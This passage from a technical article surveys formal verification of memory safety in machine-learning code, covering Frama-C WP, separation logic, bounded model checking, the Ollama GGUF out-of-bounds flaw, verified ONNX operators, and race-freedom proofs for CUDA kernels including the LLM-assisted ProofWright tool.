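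With 10 rows and 8 threads, the chunk is 2, so thread 7's range starts at row 14 and ends before row 10. A `for` loop over this range does nothing, but code that computes the number of rows as the unsigned difference between the end and the start gets over four billion. WP can prove the bounds and disjointness of the ranges as facts about integers, and it can verify one thread's work as an ordinary function. The engineer then argues from these results, outside the tool, that the threads are safe together. This argument fails for the llama.cpp server faults, where one thread frees memory that another still uses.

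### Vector instructions, assembly and C++

A large kernel may need stubs for dozens of vector instructions. Many libraries have a plain C version of each kernel, which the preprocessor selects when the vector instructions are unavailable. The plain version is much easier to verify, but its proof does not cover the vector version that runs on most users' machines.

WP cannot analyze assembly either. GNU inline assembly syntax requires the programmer to list the inputs, the outputs and any other memory the code changes. Frama-C can turn this into a list of assigned memory, which is only as reliable as the programmer's. The usual remedy is to move the assembly into a separate function, treat that function as a stub, and test its contract on real hardware.

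C++ is a larger obstacle, because the GGUF parser, one of the best candidates for verification, is a C++ file. Frama-C's experimental C++ front end, Frama-Clang, covers only part of the language. Templates, classes, exceptions and destructors add behaviour that is not visible at the line where it happens. A destructor, for example, can free memory at a closing brace.

Engineers usually extract the important function and rewrite it in C. *ACSL by Example*, a long-running collection of verified algorithms that Efremov and colleagues describe, started from C++ templates and converted them to C functions on arrays of `int`. A template used with four types becomes four C functions, each of which needs a proof. The production program should then call the C functions, because otherwise the proof covers a copy that may come to differ from the original.

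### The alternatives compared

Other verification methods avoid some of these problems, at different costs. The table uses `matmul` as the example.

| Method | What success establishes | What the engineer supplies |
|---|---|---|
| WP | Safety for all sizes the contract allows | Contract and three loop invariants |
| Separation logic | The same, and correct use of allocated memory | Contract, invariants and often steps that divide up memory |
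| Bounded model checking | Safety for sizes up to a limit | A calling function, loop limits and models of missing code |
| Abstract interpretation | Safety for the given input ranges, if no alarms remain | Input ranges, and time to examine alarms |
| Rewriting in safe Rust | A bad index stops the program | A new kernel |
| Proof on machine code | Safety of one compiled version | Contract and invariants about registers and addresses |

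### Separation logic

In separation logic, a statement about a block of memory also gives the code permission to access it. The allocation function's contract grants permission for a new block, and the release function's contract takes it back. In the example with `free_block`, the verifier would reject the write to `p[0]` because the function no longer has permission for the block. Two blocks from separate allocation calls are automatically distinct, since code cannot hold full permission for the same memory twice.

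VeriFast, CN and VST apply this idea to C, but their users have to manage the permissions. For a linked list, an engineer defines a predicate that covers all its nodes, and VeriFast usually needs commands to unfold the predicate before an access and fold it afterwards. To read one element of an array, the proof has to split that element's permission from the permission for the whole range, and CN can require an extra line that gives the index. VST users write proof scripts in Rocq, as Appel did for his matrix conversion.

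Unlike WP, VST also connects to CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves like the source, so a proof in VST can extend to the assembly that CompCert produces. Permissions also work for threads, and VeriFast and VerCors use them for concurrent programs. In the server's sleep fault, the worker thread would need permission to read the vocabulary, so the main thread could not hold the full permission needed to free it.

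### Bounded model checking with unit proofs

Bounded model checking needs no loop invariants. CBMC, a widely used tool for C, copies the body of each loop a fixed number of times, adds assertions at every memory access and uses a solver to search for an input that violates one of them. With the extents of `matmul` limited to 8, it would easily find the wrong index `i*m + j`, but it would miss the overflow that occurs only in very large matrices.

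The limit on loop passes does not weaken the check if the loop can never exceed it. ggml tensors have at most four dimensions, so a check of `ggml_nbytes` that allows four passes covers every tensor. CBMC can also verify that no execution needs more passes than the limit. The arithmetic may still be difficult for the solver, which has to treat 64-bit multiplications bit by bit.

Whole programs are too large for this method, so engineers write unit proofs, which are small functions that call the code under test with arbitrary inputs, together with loop limits and models of the functions left out. Amusuo, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Do Unit Proofs Work?*, wrote 73 of them for four embedded operating systems and put 89 known memory defects back into the code. The unit proofs found 66, and higher loop limits exposed another 8. Ten more went undetected because the solver ran out of memory.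 On average, a unit proof took 87 minutes to write and 61 seconds to run. The size of the solver's formula predicted the running time well, but the number of lines in the program barely predicted it. Short numerical code with many multiplications could therefore be slower to check than its length suggests.

*AutoSOUP* (Amusuo, Le Lievre and colleagues, 2026) automates the work with a language model, which handles small tasks while ordinary programs control the process and check the results. It starts with the file that contains the function and adds neighbouring files while time and memory allow. It then raises the limits on loops that affect a memory access. Finally, it infers preconditions that would remove the reported errors and checks whether the real callers satisfy them. If a caller doesn't, the error may be real.

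In one of the paper's examples, a loop writes to positions 0 to n of a ten-element array, where n comes from another function. If the model of that function returns at most 9, the check succeeds. If the model may return 10, the check finds the write past the end. The check would also miss the fault if it covered only one pass of the loop.

AutoSOUP produced valid unit proofs for 93% of 57 functions with known vulnerabilities, taking about two hours and costing about $3 per function on average. It exposed 40 of 60 recreated flaws, while a general coding agent exposed 17. The agent's successful unit proofs exercised an average of 58 lines of code, compared with 109 for AutoSOUP, but reported more verified properties (465 compared with 370) because CBMC counts a property in code it never reaches as verified. These counts therefore need the same caution as WP's "100%".

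Six of the 20 missed flaws cannot be triggered in the project's own code or default configuration. CBMC missed two others because it reports an access only when it leaves the whole allocated object, so it does not catch a write that runs past one field of a structure into another. Quantised tensors have the same problem because each tensor is allocated as one array of blocks. A kernel that writes a 17th byte of weights into a block overwrites the next block's scale without leaving the array.

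AutoSOUP excludes code in which threads share memory, and its call graph may be incomplete where a program uses function pointers. Its results are for operating systems, so its success rate on tensor code is unknown.

### Abstract interpretation

Abstract interpretation analyzes a program using approximate values, such as an interval that contains every value a variable can take. It covers all executions for the stated inputs and computes its own loop invariants. Frama-C's Eva plug-in uses this method and also handles many casts that the Typed model cannot.

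If `matmul` runs only on 64 by 64 matrices, the analyser finds that i and j lie between 0 and 63. The position i·64 + j is then at most 63·64 + 63 = 4,095, the last index in an array of 4,096 elements, so the analyser can prove the access safe without a hand-written invariant.

Now suppose m and n can each be anything from 1 to 1,000. The interval for i·n + j reaches 999,999, while the buffer may have a single element. The analyser raises an alarm even though the code is correct, because intervals do not record that i < m and that the buffer has m·n elements. More precise analyses track relations between variables, but usually only linear ones, which exclude the product m·n. Abstract interpretation therefore suits embedded programs with fixed shapes better than a general tensor library.

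### Automatic verifiers on neural-network code

*Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) measured how well automatic tools verify machine learning code. Its benchmark, NeuroCodeBench 2.0, has 912 C programs, from single mathematical functions to complete networks with up to 170,000 parameters. The team knew in advance whether each program satisfies its stated property.

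In a test of eight verifiers, including bounded model checkers, the tools on average gave the correct verdict on 11% of the tasks, a wrong one on 3%, and none on the rest. Roughly one verdict in five was therefore wrong. The tools could not reliably handle more than one neural network layer at a time, and supplying source code for functions such as the hyperbolic tangent made little difference.

These results are weak evidence about memory safety, because the properties relate a network's inputs to its outputs. One task concerns the SoftSign function, x / (|x| + 1), which should never decrease as x increases but sometimes does in 32-bit arithmetic. Its value is 0.9375 at 15 but 0.93749994 at about 15.000003. A solver has to reason about every rounding step to find this, whereas the bounds of an array access usually depend only on integers. The wrong verdicts are still a reason to confirm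 an automatic result with a second tool, especially a verdict that the code is safe.

### Rewriting in a safer language

Rust and Go check array bounds while the program runs. Rust's compiler also rejects most uses after free, and Go prevents them by freeing memory only when no ordinary pointer refers to it. A size calculation can still wrap around and produce a block that is too small. A write past the end of that block then stops the program instead of corrupting memory, though an attacker may still be able to use this to crash the server.

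Both languages allow exceptions to their memory safety rules. Rust programmers can use `unsafe` blocks to skip bounds checks in inner loops or to use raw pointers, and Rust does not check the code in C or CUDA libraries that a program calls. Amusuo, Patil and colleagues point out that many Rust projects still depend on unsafe code and on C and C++ libraries. In a machine learning program, this code is likely to include the kernels.

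NVD's *CVE-2026-7482 Detail* describes an out-of-bounds read in versions before 0.17.1 of Ollama, a program written largely in Go that runs models locally. A GGUF file could declare a tensor larger than the file itself. When the server converted the model to another number format, it read past the end of its buffer and could copy keys, system prompts and other users' conversations into the new model. The attacker could then have the server upload that model to a registry they chose. Neither the conversion nor the upload required a login. Ollama accepts only local connections by default, but many operators open it to the network, and The Hacker News' *Ollama Out-of-Bounds Read Vulnerability Allows Remote Process Memory Leak* (2026) reported that the flaw probably affected over 300,000 servers.

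The Hacker News traces the fault to Go's `unsafe` package, which bypasses the language's memory checks. CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates vulnerability reports, describes either the same flaw or a closely related one under another number, CVE-2026-5757. In that account, the code took the element count from the file's header without verifying it and passed it to `unsafe.Slice`, which builds an array view from a pointer and a length. Go still checks each index, but against the length from the file, so an index past the end of the real data can pass.

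The claim that Ollama's developers lost an existing check when they rewrote the C++ loader comes from a weaker source, Suiche (2026), *Bleeding Llama*, a blog post written by an AI agent. According to the post, the C++ loader counts the bytes left in the file and refuses any read that exceeds them, and the Go version has no such check. The post attributes the leak to uninitialised memory in a buffer that its sample code creates with Go's `make`, which is doubtful because `make` fills new memory with zeros. The NVD record instead describes a read past the end of the buffer.

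A proof about the C++ loader would not have covered the Go code. The specification could have carried over, because a tensor's declared bytes must lie within the file in either language, but the engineers would have had to prove this condition again for the Go code or check it at run time.

### Proofs on machine code

A verifier can also check the instructions that the processor executes instead of the source code. Templates, casts, intrinsics and inline assembly then become ordinary instructions, and the proof no longer relies on the compiler. Cryptographers have used this approach for small, hand-written assembly routines that run unchanged for years.

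A proof about machine instructions requires a mathematical model of the processor, and its invariants refer to registers and addresses instead of source variables such as i, j and n. A new compiler version can change the instructions and break the proof, and a kernel with versions for x86 and ARM needs a separate proof for each. This labour is one reason researchers have begun to give such proofs to AI agents. The method suits the innermost routine of a matrix multiplication better than it suits a GGUF parser, because the routine is short, is often already written in assembly, and changes less frequently.

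## From single operators to a whole network

A verified matrix multiplication is safe only if its callers satisfy its precondition. In a network, the caller is the forward pass, the function that runs the model's operators in order and gives each one the results of earlier ones. WP checks it like any other caller, using only the operators' contracts, so the work grows with the number of calls and not with the number of weights.

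Analysing a whole network as one program can be much harder than analysing a single operator. In *CAISAR*, which presents a platform for checking AI systems, Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues (2022) tried Frama-C's Eva plug-in on networks converted to C. Eva did not scale, and even a naive Python analyser built for neural networks soon outperformed it. Those experiments analysed the networks' outputs, which depend on every weight, whereas the memory safety of a forward pass depends mostly on tensor shapes.

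### Two operators in a row

The example below chains two one-dimensional operators. `conv5` slides a window of five weights along an input of length n, where the window fits in n − 4 positions. `pool2` keeps the larger of each pair of neighbours.

```c
/*@ requires n >= 5;
    requires \valid_read(x + (0 .. n-1));
    requires \valid(y + (0 .. n-5));
    requires \separated(y + (0 .. n-5), x + (0 .. n-1));
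    assigns  y[0 .. n-5];
    ensures  \result == n - 4; */
int conv5(const float *x, int n, float *y);

/*@ requires n >= 2;
    requires \valid_read(x + (0 .. n-1));
    requires \valid(y + (0 .. n/2 - 1));
    requires \separated(y + (0 .. n/2 - 1), x + (0 .. n-1));
    assigns  y[0 .. n/2 - 1];
    ensures  \result == n / 2; */
int pool2(const float *x, int n, float *y);

/*@ requires n >= 6;
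    requires \valid_read(x + (0 .. n-1));
    requires \valid(t + (0 .. n-5));
    requires \valid(y + (0 .. (n-4)/2 - 1));
    requires \separated(t + (0 .. n-5), x + (0 .. n-1));
    requires \separated(y + (0 .. (n-4)/2 - 1), t + (0 .. n-5));
    assigns  t[0 .. n-5], y[0 .. (n-4)/2 - 1]; */
int forward(const float *x, int n, float *t, float *y)
{
    int k = conv5(x, n, t);
    return pool2(t, k, y);
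}
```

At the call to `pool2`, WP can assume the postcondition of `conv5`, which gives k = n − 4. It has to prove that k ≥ 2, which follows from n ≥ 6, and that `t` is readable up to position k − 1 = n − 5, which the precondition of `forward` guarantees. Without the postcondition, k could be any integer and both proofs would fail.

The bound n ≥ 6 comes from the pooling step. If `forward` copied the bound n ≥ 5 from `conv5`, an input of five elements would leave one element after the convolution, and `pool2` needs two. The engineer would see from the failed obligation that the bound must be raised. In a longer network, the requirements of late operators propagate back through earlier ones until they become conditions on the input.

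Sá and colleagues, the University of Minho students who verified three ONNX operators, began with a chain of two. They applied Clip, which limits numbers to a range, to the output of Where, which picks each element from one of two tensors. The solvers proved Clip's preconditions from Where's contract without a timeout.

### Output sizes

Real convolutions have more parameters, and the output extent in each dimension is

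out = ⌊(in + pad − d·(k − 1) − 1) / s⌋ + 1

Here *in* is the input extent, *pad* is the total padding on both sides, *k* is the window size, *d* is the spacing between window elements (the dilation), and *s* is the number of positions the window moves at each step. *s* is also called a stride, but it is unrelated to strides in memory. For a 28 by 28 image, a window of 5, two elements of padding on each side and a step of 1, the output extent is (28 + 4 − 4 − 1) / 1 + 1 = 28. Pooling with a window of 2 and a step of 2 then gives ⌊(28 − 1 − 1) / 2⌋ + 1 = 14.

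The same formula keeps the accesses in bounds. The last window starts at position (out − 1)·s, which is at most in + pad − d·(k − 1) − 1 because rounding down never increases a quotient. The window's last element is d·(k − 1) positions later, so its position is at most in + pad − 1, the last position in the padded input.

The argument fails if the window is larger than the padded input. With an input of 4, a window of 5, a step of 2 and no padding, the numerator is −1. Rounding −1/2 down gives −1, so the output should be empty, but C rounds towards zero and returns an extent of 1. The kernel would then read a fifth element from a four-element input. ACSL's division also rounds towards zero, so a contract that copies the formula specifies the same wrong extent. The contract needs the precondition in + pad ≥ d·(k − 1) + 1.

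ONNX also lets a pooling operator round its output size up. With an input of length 10, a window of 3 and a step of 2, rounding down gives 4 and rounding up gives 5. If the program rounds down when it allocates the buffer and a two-dimensional kernel rounds up, the kernel writes 25 elements into a buffer that holds 16.

Some output shapes depend on the values in an input tensor. ONNX's Reshape operator receives the new shape as a tensor, in which one entry may be −1, meaning that the operator should infer that extent, and a 0 normally means that the extent is copied from the input. For a 2 by 3 by 4 tensor, the shape (0, −1) becomes 2 by 12. The shape (5, −1) has no valid result because 5 does not divide 24. Integer division would give 5 by 4, which has only 20 elements, so the contract has to require that the input and output have the same number of elements. The students' first Reshape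 contract ignored both special values, and they rewrote it for the final version.

### The LeNet-5 proof

The project then scaled the method to LeNet-5, a small network from 1998 that recognises handwritten digits. Sá and colleagues report that WP proved all 325 obligations in under a second each on average. An earlier version fixed the input at 28 by 28, but the final one uses the output-size formula for convolution and pooling, so it covers any valid input shape.

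All the operators in the proof are stubs. The proof shows that the forward pass calls each operator with arguments that satisfy its contract. The slides list six operators for LeNet-5: convolution, max pooling, addition, ReLU (which replaces negative numbers with zero), Reshape and Identity. None of these is among the three with proved bodies, which are Clip, Where and matrix multiplication. The 325 proofs therefore cover none of the loops that do LeNet-5's arithmetic. If someone supplied verified bodies under exactly the same contracts, the two sets of proofs would combine without any change to the chain. The students leave the element-by-element correctness of convolution to future work.

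In the project's first stage, Sá and colleagues ran WP on the Where operator and its helper functions, and 8 of 176 proof obligations timed out, all in a function that calls `malloc`. For LeNet-5, they therefore removed allocation from the forward pass and passed its 27 intermediate buffers as parameters.

The forward pass needs a precondition that its buffers are disjoint, because WP's standard memory model does not assume that pointer parameters refer to separate memory. WP proves each call's separation requirement from this precondition. The slides describe the disjointness itself as proved, but whoever calls the forward pass has to establish it for all 351 pairs of buffers. This is easy for a caller that declares 27 global arrays of fixed size, since distinct arrays never overlap. A caller that allocates the buffers with `malloc` faces the difficulty that the students avoided.

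An axiom from the first stage is more worrying. To use a tensor's element count in contracts, the students declared a logical function and described it with axioms, which WP assumes without proof. One axiom defines the count as the product of the extents, and another limits it to 2,147,483,647. Their contract allowed four extents of up to 1,000 each, whose product can reach 10¹², so the axioms contradict each other. Any statement can be proved from a contradiction. A solver may never find this one, and the operators may well be safe, but the proofs no longer guarantee that. The bound belongs in each operator's precondition, where callers would have to prove it. If the LeNet-5 proof kept these axioms, someone should repeat it without them.

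### C generated from a proved program

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (2026), which defines a language for stating properties of neural networks, reports that ONNX had no formal semantics as of May 2026. The contracts above therefore also depend on an English description of each operator. SONNX (Safe ONNX), a working group of companies and universities that includes Airbus, Thales and the University of Minho, is trying to write a formal semantics for safety-critical uses. In *SONNX*, Jenn describes the aim as a safety profile that does not diverge from the ONNX standard.

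*Dependable AI*, an announcement by Critical Software, a company in the group, describes a paper on operators accepted at SAIV 2026, a symposium on AI verification. The paper's code is in the repository of *Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. The repository's guide lists operators including addition, sigmoid, convolution and matrix multiplication. The repository also specifies one small network, a logistic regression.

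Each operator starts as a document with a textual description, a mathematical definition and examples. The team uses it to write an abstract Why3 specification, which defines the result as a function on mathematical tensors. A concrete Why3 program computes the result with loops over a C-like data structure. Why3 generates proof obligations to show that the concrete program refines the specification, meaning that its output, read back as a mathematical tensor, equals the specified result. Why3 then translates the concrete program into C, a step called extraction.

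The proof covers only the Why3 code, before its extraction to C. Files called drivers specify which C type or expression replaces each Why3 symbol, and the repository's workflow does not prove the drivers correct. If a driver replaced a 64-bit index with a 32-bit `int`, the extracted code could overflow on large tensors while every Why3 proof remained valid. The workflow compiles the C with GCC, which checks only that the code is well formed. Anyone who relies on the result has to trust the extractor and the drivers, as well as the compiler and solvers that WP users also trust.

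The student project can reduce this trust, because its C code for the operators also came from Why3. Adding ACSL contracts to the extracted C code and running WP on it provides a second proof, about the C code itself. A person still has to check that the two specifications agree.

| | C verified with WP | C extracted from Why3 |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Programmers can tune the loops, as far as WP can handle them | Limited by the code that the extractor produces |
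| Readability | Reviewers see the contract next to the code that runs | Reviewers see a short mathematical definition, but the C is a by-product |
| What must be believed | The ACSL contracts and WP's model of C | The Why3 specification, the extractor and the drivers |

To test optimised code, Critical Software suggests using the extracted operators as an oracle, a trusted program whose results testers compare with those of the optimised code. The comparison needs a tolerance, since a reordered sum can round differently. It also gives little assurance about memory safety, because a stray read that leaves the output unchanged would pass the test.

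WP suits a team that already has C kernels to protect. Extraction makes more sense for a new system that needs certification and can accept slower code.

### What a production executor adds

DATE's *Optimizing tensor operations for performance*, a conference talk on critical embedded systems, notes that compiling for speed and low memory use requires very different techniques from proving conformance to a model. A program that runs large models doesn't have enough memory to give every intermediate tensor its own buffer. In the two-operator example, `forward` has no clause separating `y` from `x` and doesn't need one, because nothing reads `x` after the convolution, so the output could overwrite the input. A precondition requiring all 27 LeNet-5 buffers to be separate would forbid such reuse.

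The weaker condition concerns lifetimes. A tensor is live from the step that writes it to the last step that reads it. If two tensors are live at the same time, their ranges in the shared buffer must not overlap:

offset_a + size_a ≤ offset_b or offset_b + size_b ≤ offset_a

Suppose one operator turns a 100-megabyte tensor A into a 60-megabyte tensor B, and a second turns B into a 100-megabyte tensor C. C can reuse A's memory, so the buffer needs 160 megabytes instead of 260. If a later step adds A to C, as in networks with skip connections, A must stay in memory and C needs its own space. If the planner put C in A's place anyway, the program would add C to itself. Unless the overwritten tensor held indices or a shape, every access would still be in bounds, so a proof of memory safety alone would not detect the mistake.

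In-place operations write the result over an input. ReLU can safely do this because it reads each element before overwriting it, but an in-place call violates a contract with a plain `\separated` clause. The clause must be `y == x || \separated(...)`, which still excludes partial overlap. For functional correctness, the postcondition must refer to the input's old values, and the loop invariant must state that the elements not yet processed are unchanged.

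Broadcasting can make in-place operation unsafe. Adding a row of four numbers to a 3 by 4 matrix gives 12 results, which fit in the matrix's buffer. If the executor wrote them to the row's buffer instead, it would write eight elements past the end.

Buffer lifetimes also depend on scheduling. If a network splits into two branches that run one after the other, the second branch can reuse the first one's buffers. If the branches run at the same time, threads that share those buffers overwrite each other's data, even though each kernel meets its contract when it runs alone. The planner must compute lifetimes for every order that the scheduler allows. Critical Software's announcement describes a second paper, accepted at the OVERLAY 2026 workshop, which defines a semantics for ONNX graphs that allows several execution orders and proves that a concrete implementation is deterministic and correct.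 The announcement does not mention buffer reuse or threads.

Embedded systems can fix these choices in advance. emmtrix's *ONNX Community Meetup 2026* (2026), a page from a company that builds an ONNX-to-C compiler, lists shape inference, evaluation order and explicit tensor arrays among the problems its developers had to solve. When the generated C fixes all three, the separation conditions become comparisons between constants, which solvers prove easily.

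Many programs also rewrite the graph before running it, for example by merging neighbouring operators. A proof about the original forward pass then does not apply to the program that runs. *DiTOX* (Louloudakis and Rajan, 2025) presents a tool that detects and locates faults in the ONNX Optimizer, part of the official ONNX project. An engineer can verify the forward pass of the optimised graph instead, but has to repeat the proof whenever the optimiser's output changes.

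The executor must also establish the first precondition from a model file. The draft security document for ONNX's core library (ONNX, 2026) does not cover inference engines such as ONNX Runtime. ONNX also warns that loading a model does not run the checker, and that a model that passes validation may still contain operators that break the specification. For instance, a file could give a pooling operator a step of 0, which makes the output-size formula divide by zero. The executor therefore has to check the attributes and shapes before the first call, and WP can verify that these checks imply the precondition of the forward pass.

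## GPU kernels

The proofs described so far follow one sequence of steps through an operator. On a graphics processor (GPU), thousands of threads run the same function at once, each on its own part of the data. CUDA programmers call such a function a kernel. Every thread must stay in bounds, as on an ordinary processor. But other threads can change memory while a thread is using it, so the proof has to cover all of them together.

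### Threads, blocks and barriers

Launching a kernel starts a grid of blocks, each with the same number of threads. CUDA gives every thread the number of its block (`blockIdx.x`), its position in the block (`threadIdx.x`) and the block size (`blockDim.x`). Most kernels combine these into a single thread number, `blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x`. With 256 threads per block, thread 5 of block 2 has the number 2·256 + 5 = 517. All threads can access global memory, which holds the tensors, and each block also has a smaller, faster shared memory. The barrier `__syncthreads()` makes each thread wait until every thread in its block has arrived, but does not synchronize threads in different blocks.

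*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (Donaldson, 2026) defines a data race as two threads accessing the same location when at least one of them writes and no synchronisation orders the accesses. A race often only corrupts some numbers, but if the location holds an index or a length, it can send a later access out of bounds. Races also invalidate the reasoning behind a proof. After `k = 3`, the rule for assignments treats k as 3 until the same code changes it, which is wrong if another thread can write k. A safety proof for a GPU kernel therefore also has to exclude races.

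Tests often miss data races. *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo et al., 2025) includes a sigmoid kernel, written by the language model GPT-4.1, in which each thread handles four numbers. If the length is not a multiple of 4, thread 0 of each block also processes the leftover elements, and several blocks can write the same ones. The kernel compiled and passed repeated unit tests, and Nvidia's race checker did not find the fault. Block b starts b·`blockDim.x` elements into the leftover part, which has at most three elements, so two blocks collide only if each block has one or two threads. Ordinary launches use far more, which probably explains why the race went undetected. A proof for all block sizes would fail until someone corrected the code or added a minimum block size to the precondition.

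### Permissions on an elementwise kernel

VerCors uses the permissions of separation logic to rule out data races. A thread needs permission 1 to write to a location and any positive fraction to read it, and the permissions held across all threads for a location never add up to more than 1. So if one thread can write to a location, no other thread can read or write to it. Many threads can read a location if none of them writes to it.

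The kernel below computes ReLU, with slightly simplified annotations. VerCors uses the name `\gtid` for the thread's number.

```c
/*@ requires \pointer_length(x) >= n && \pointer_length(y) >= n;
    requires \gtid < n ==> Perm(x[\gtid], read);
    requires \gtid < n ==> Perm(y[\gtid], write); */
__global__ void relu(float *x, float *y, int n)
{
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) y[i] = x[i] > 0 ? x[i] : 0;
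}
```

The proof for a single thread is short. The thread reaches the last line only if `i < n`, and the precondition then gives it permission to read `x[i]` and write `y[i]`. The length clauses ensure that both elements exist.

VerCors must also show that the launch can give the threads all these permissions at once. For `y`, this requires that no two threads have the same number. If a block has B threads, thread i is in block i / B, rounded down, and its position in the block is the remainder, so different threads have different numbers. If n is 1,000 and the program launches four blocks of 256 threads, threads 0 to 999 each receive permission for one element of `y`, and threads 1,000 to 1,023 receive no permissions and access nothing.

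If the programmer writes `y[threadIdx.x]` by mistake, thread 5 of every block writes `y[5]`. These writes are in bounds, so a proof of bounds alone would succeed. But four threads would need permission 1 for the same element, so VerCors would reject the kernel.

Inputs are easier to share. In a matrix multiplication, many threads read the same row of `a`. With 1,024 threads, each can receive 1/1024 of the permission for every element of `a`, and the fractions add up to 1.

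Like a plain `\separated` clause, the contract for `relu` rules out an in-place call, because thread i would need permission 1 plus a further fraction for the same element, and the total cannot exceed 1. To allow the call, a programmer has to write a second contract that requires a single full permission per element.

### Why a reduction fails

A reduction combines many elements into one result. Here is a first attempt at a sum:

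```c
__global__ void sum(float *x, float *total, int n)
{
    int i = blockIdx.x * blockDim.x + threadIdx.x;
    if (i < n) total[0] += x[i];
}
```

Every access is in bounds if `total` has one element. But each of the n threads needs permission 1 for `total[0]`, so no launch with n above 1 can satisfy the precondition. The code is indeed wrong. If `total[0]` is 5 and two threads add 1 and 2, both may read the 5 before either writes. One then writes 6 and the other 7, but the correct result is 8.

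One remedy for data races is CUDA's atomic addition, which reads, adds and writes in one indivisible step. The verifier needs a separate rule for atomic operations, because many threads can legitimately change the same location. The order of the additions still varies from run to run, which may change the rounding.

The other remedy uses a barrier. Each thread adds up its own share of the elements and stores the result `s` in its own element of an array `part` in shared memory. After the barrier, thread 0 adds up the array:

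```c
part[threadIdx.x] = s;
/*@ requires Perm(part[threadIdx.x], write);
    ensures  threadIdx.x == 0 ==>
      (\forall* int t; 0 <= t && t < blockDim.x;
                       Perm(part[t], read)); */
__syncthreads();
if (threadIdx.x == 0)
    for (int t = 0; t < blockDim.x; t++) block_sum += part[t];
```

Under the barrier's contract, every thread gives up its permission to write one element, and thread 0 receives permission to read all of them. This is sound because every thread in the block has reached the barrier by then, so none can still be writing. Without the barrier, thread 0 has no permission to read `part[1]`, so the proof fails there. The barrier synchronizes only the threads within a block, so thread 0 of each block has to store its block's sum in a separate element of global memory, and a second kernel can add up these sums.

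Some kernels are free of races only for certain data. *KernelArmor* describes a machine-optimised kernel that copies entries out of a cache and then sets them to zero, at positions it reads from an array. If the array contains the same position twice, one block can clear an entry before another has copied it, so the second block gets zeros even though all the accesses are aligned and in bounds. The contract could require the positions to be distinct, but if callers may legitimately repeat a position, the code has to change.

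### GPUVerify

An earlier tool, GPUVerify, checks for races without asking the programmer for permissions. Donaldson began it in 2011 with collaborators at Imperial College London and Microsoft Research. If barriers are the only synchronisation and a kernel has no races, its result does not depend on the order in which the threads run. GPUVerify can therefore translate the kernel into a sequential program with one fixed order and check that program for races. Since a race involves two threads, the sequential program models only two, with arbitrary different numbers i and j. In `relu` these threads write different elements, i and j, but in the faulty `sum` both write `total[0]`, which is a race.

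GPUVerify represents all the other threads with an abstract version of shared memory that loses most of what they wrote. This keeps the program it checks small but causes false alarms. Suppose a kernel fills an array `pos` with distinct positions and, after a barrier, each thread writes `y[pos[i]]`. The kernel has no race, but GPUVerify reports one because the abstraction drops the fact that the positions are distinct. Programmers can supply this fact in a barrier invariant. Donaldson writes that such kernels were a minority and GPUVerify handled most kernels in real benchmark suites.

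Loops were the greater difficulty. GPUVerify guesses many candidate loop invariants and discards those it cannot prove until it can prove all the remaining ones together. According to *Implementing and Evaluating Candidate-Based Invariant Generation* (2016), weak invariants are the tool's most common limitation in practice. When the invariants are too weak to prove a kernel race-free, GPUVerify reports a possible race, and the user sees the same kind of report whether or not the race is real.

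*KernelArmor* notes that GPUVerify does not check array bounds by default, so a kernel that passes may still access memory out of bounds. VerCors checks bounds and races together and can prove functional correctness, but it needs far more annotation.

VerCors can also be slow. A large array often has more elements than the grid has threads, so thread g processes elements g, g + T, g + 2T and so on, where T is the number of threads. The annotations then contain a statement about `y[g + k*T]` for every k. The solver decides when to use such a statement by matching patterns, and the language that VerCors translates to does not allow arithmetic such as `g + k*T` in these patterns. In *Scalable Deductive Verification of Data-Level Parallel Programs*, van den Haak, Wijs and Huisman (2026) automatically rewrite the statement to cover every `y[z]` for which z − g is a multiple of T within the right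 range, so that the pattern is `y[z]`. They proved the rewriting correct in about 2,500 lines of Lean. Together with annotations that mark arrays as non-overlapping or read-only, it made verification of typical GPU kernels nine times faster on average.

### ProofWright

Few CUDA programmers know how to write VerCors annotations, and few public examples exist. In ProofWright, Chatterjee and colleagues at Nvidia, Georgia Tech and Stanford have a language model write the annotations. The prompt includes about 12,000 words of syntax, annotated kernels and common errors with their corrections. It also includes a guide to proof strategies. The model first derives this guide from ten hand-annotated programs and extends it after successful proofs, and a person reviews the changes. VerCors checks each attempt, and the model uses the error messages to revise its annotations.

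The test set was KernelBench level 1, a set of 100 PyTorch programs that each perform a single operation, such as a convolution or a softmax. Another model, Claude-4-Sonnet, had written a CUDA kernel for each. ProofWright proved 74 of the 100 kernels memory-safe and free of races. Without the guide in its prompt, it proved none, or 13 when the prompt also included the ten annotated programs.

Chatterjee and colleagues attribute 17 of the 26 failures to the solver and 9 to the model, which could not find the right permissions for patterns such as an index that the kernel reads from an array. One solver failure was a matrix multiplication that adds four products in each pass. VerCors could not prove that every access was in bounds, although it was. The proof succeeded when the researchers deleted two of the four terms, or when they kept all four and manually limited which facts the solver could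 use. Products of variables are the main cause, as in the index bound for `matmul`, and on a GPU the solver must handle them for every block and thread number.

The 74% figure depends on the preconditions. Chatterjee and colleagues told the model to find the weakest ones, but they checked only that the contracts were not trivially impossible to satisfy. The model often fixed the launch configuration, for example at 256 threads per block, and a proof that assumes 256 threads per block does not cover other block sizes.

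ProofWright also tries to prove that a kernel computes what the PyTorch program specifies. An ordinary program translates the PyTorch code into a Rocq definition. The model then writes a Rocq definition of what the CUDA kernel computes, proves that the two agree, and turns the result into a VerCors postcondition. This worked for 14 of the 100 kernels, all elementwise. For three loss functions, it verified the elementwise kernel but not the reduction that follows.

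Most of the Rocq definitions use integers or real numbers, which can hide differences from floating-point arithmetic. One proof shows that ReLU equals (x + |x|) / 2. This is true of integers, but in 32-bit floating point the sum overflows to infinity when x = 2·10³⁸, while ReLU should return x.

The step from Rocq to the VerCors postcondition is the weakest, because a language model performs it and no tool checks it. Chatterjee and colleagues compared the annotations with the definitions by hand, but the ReLU kernel printed in the paper computes x + |x|/2 instead of (x + |x|)/2, and its postcondition contains the same error. For x = 2, this gives 3 instead of 2. The error may be only in the printed listing, but VerCors would accept the kernel as printed because the code meets its postcondition.

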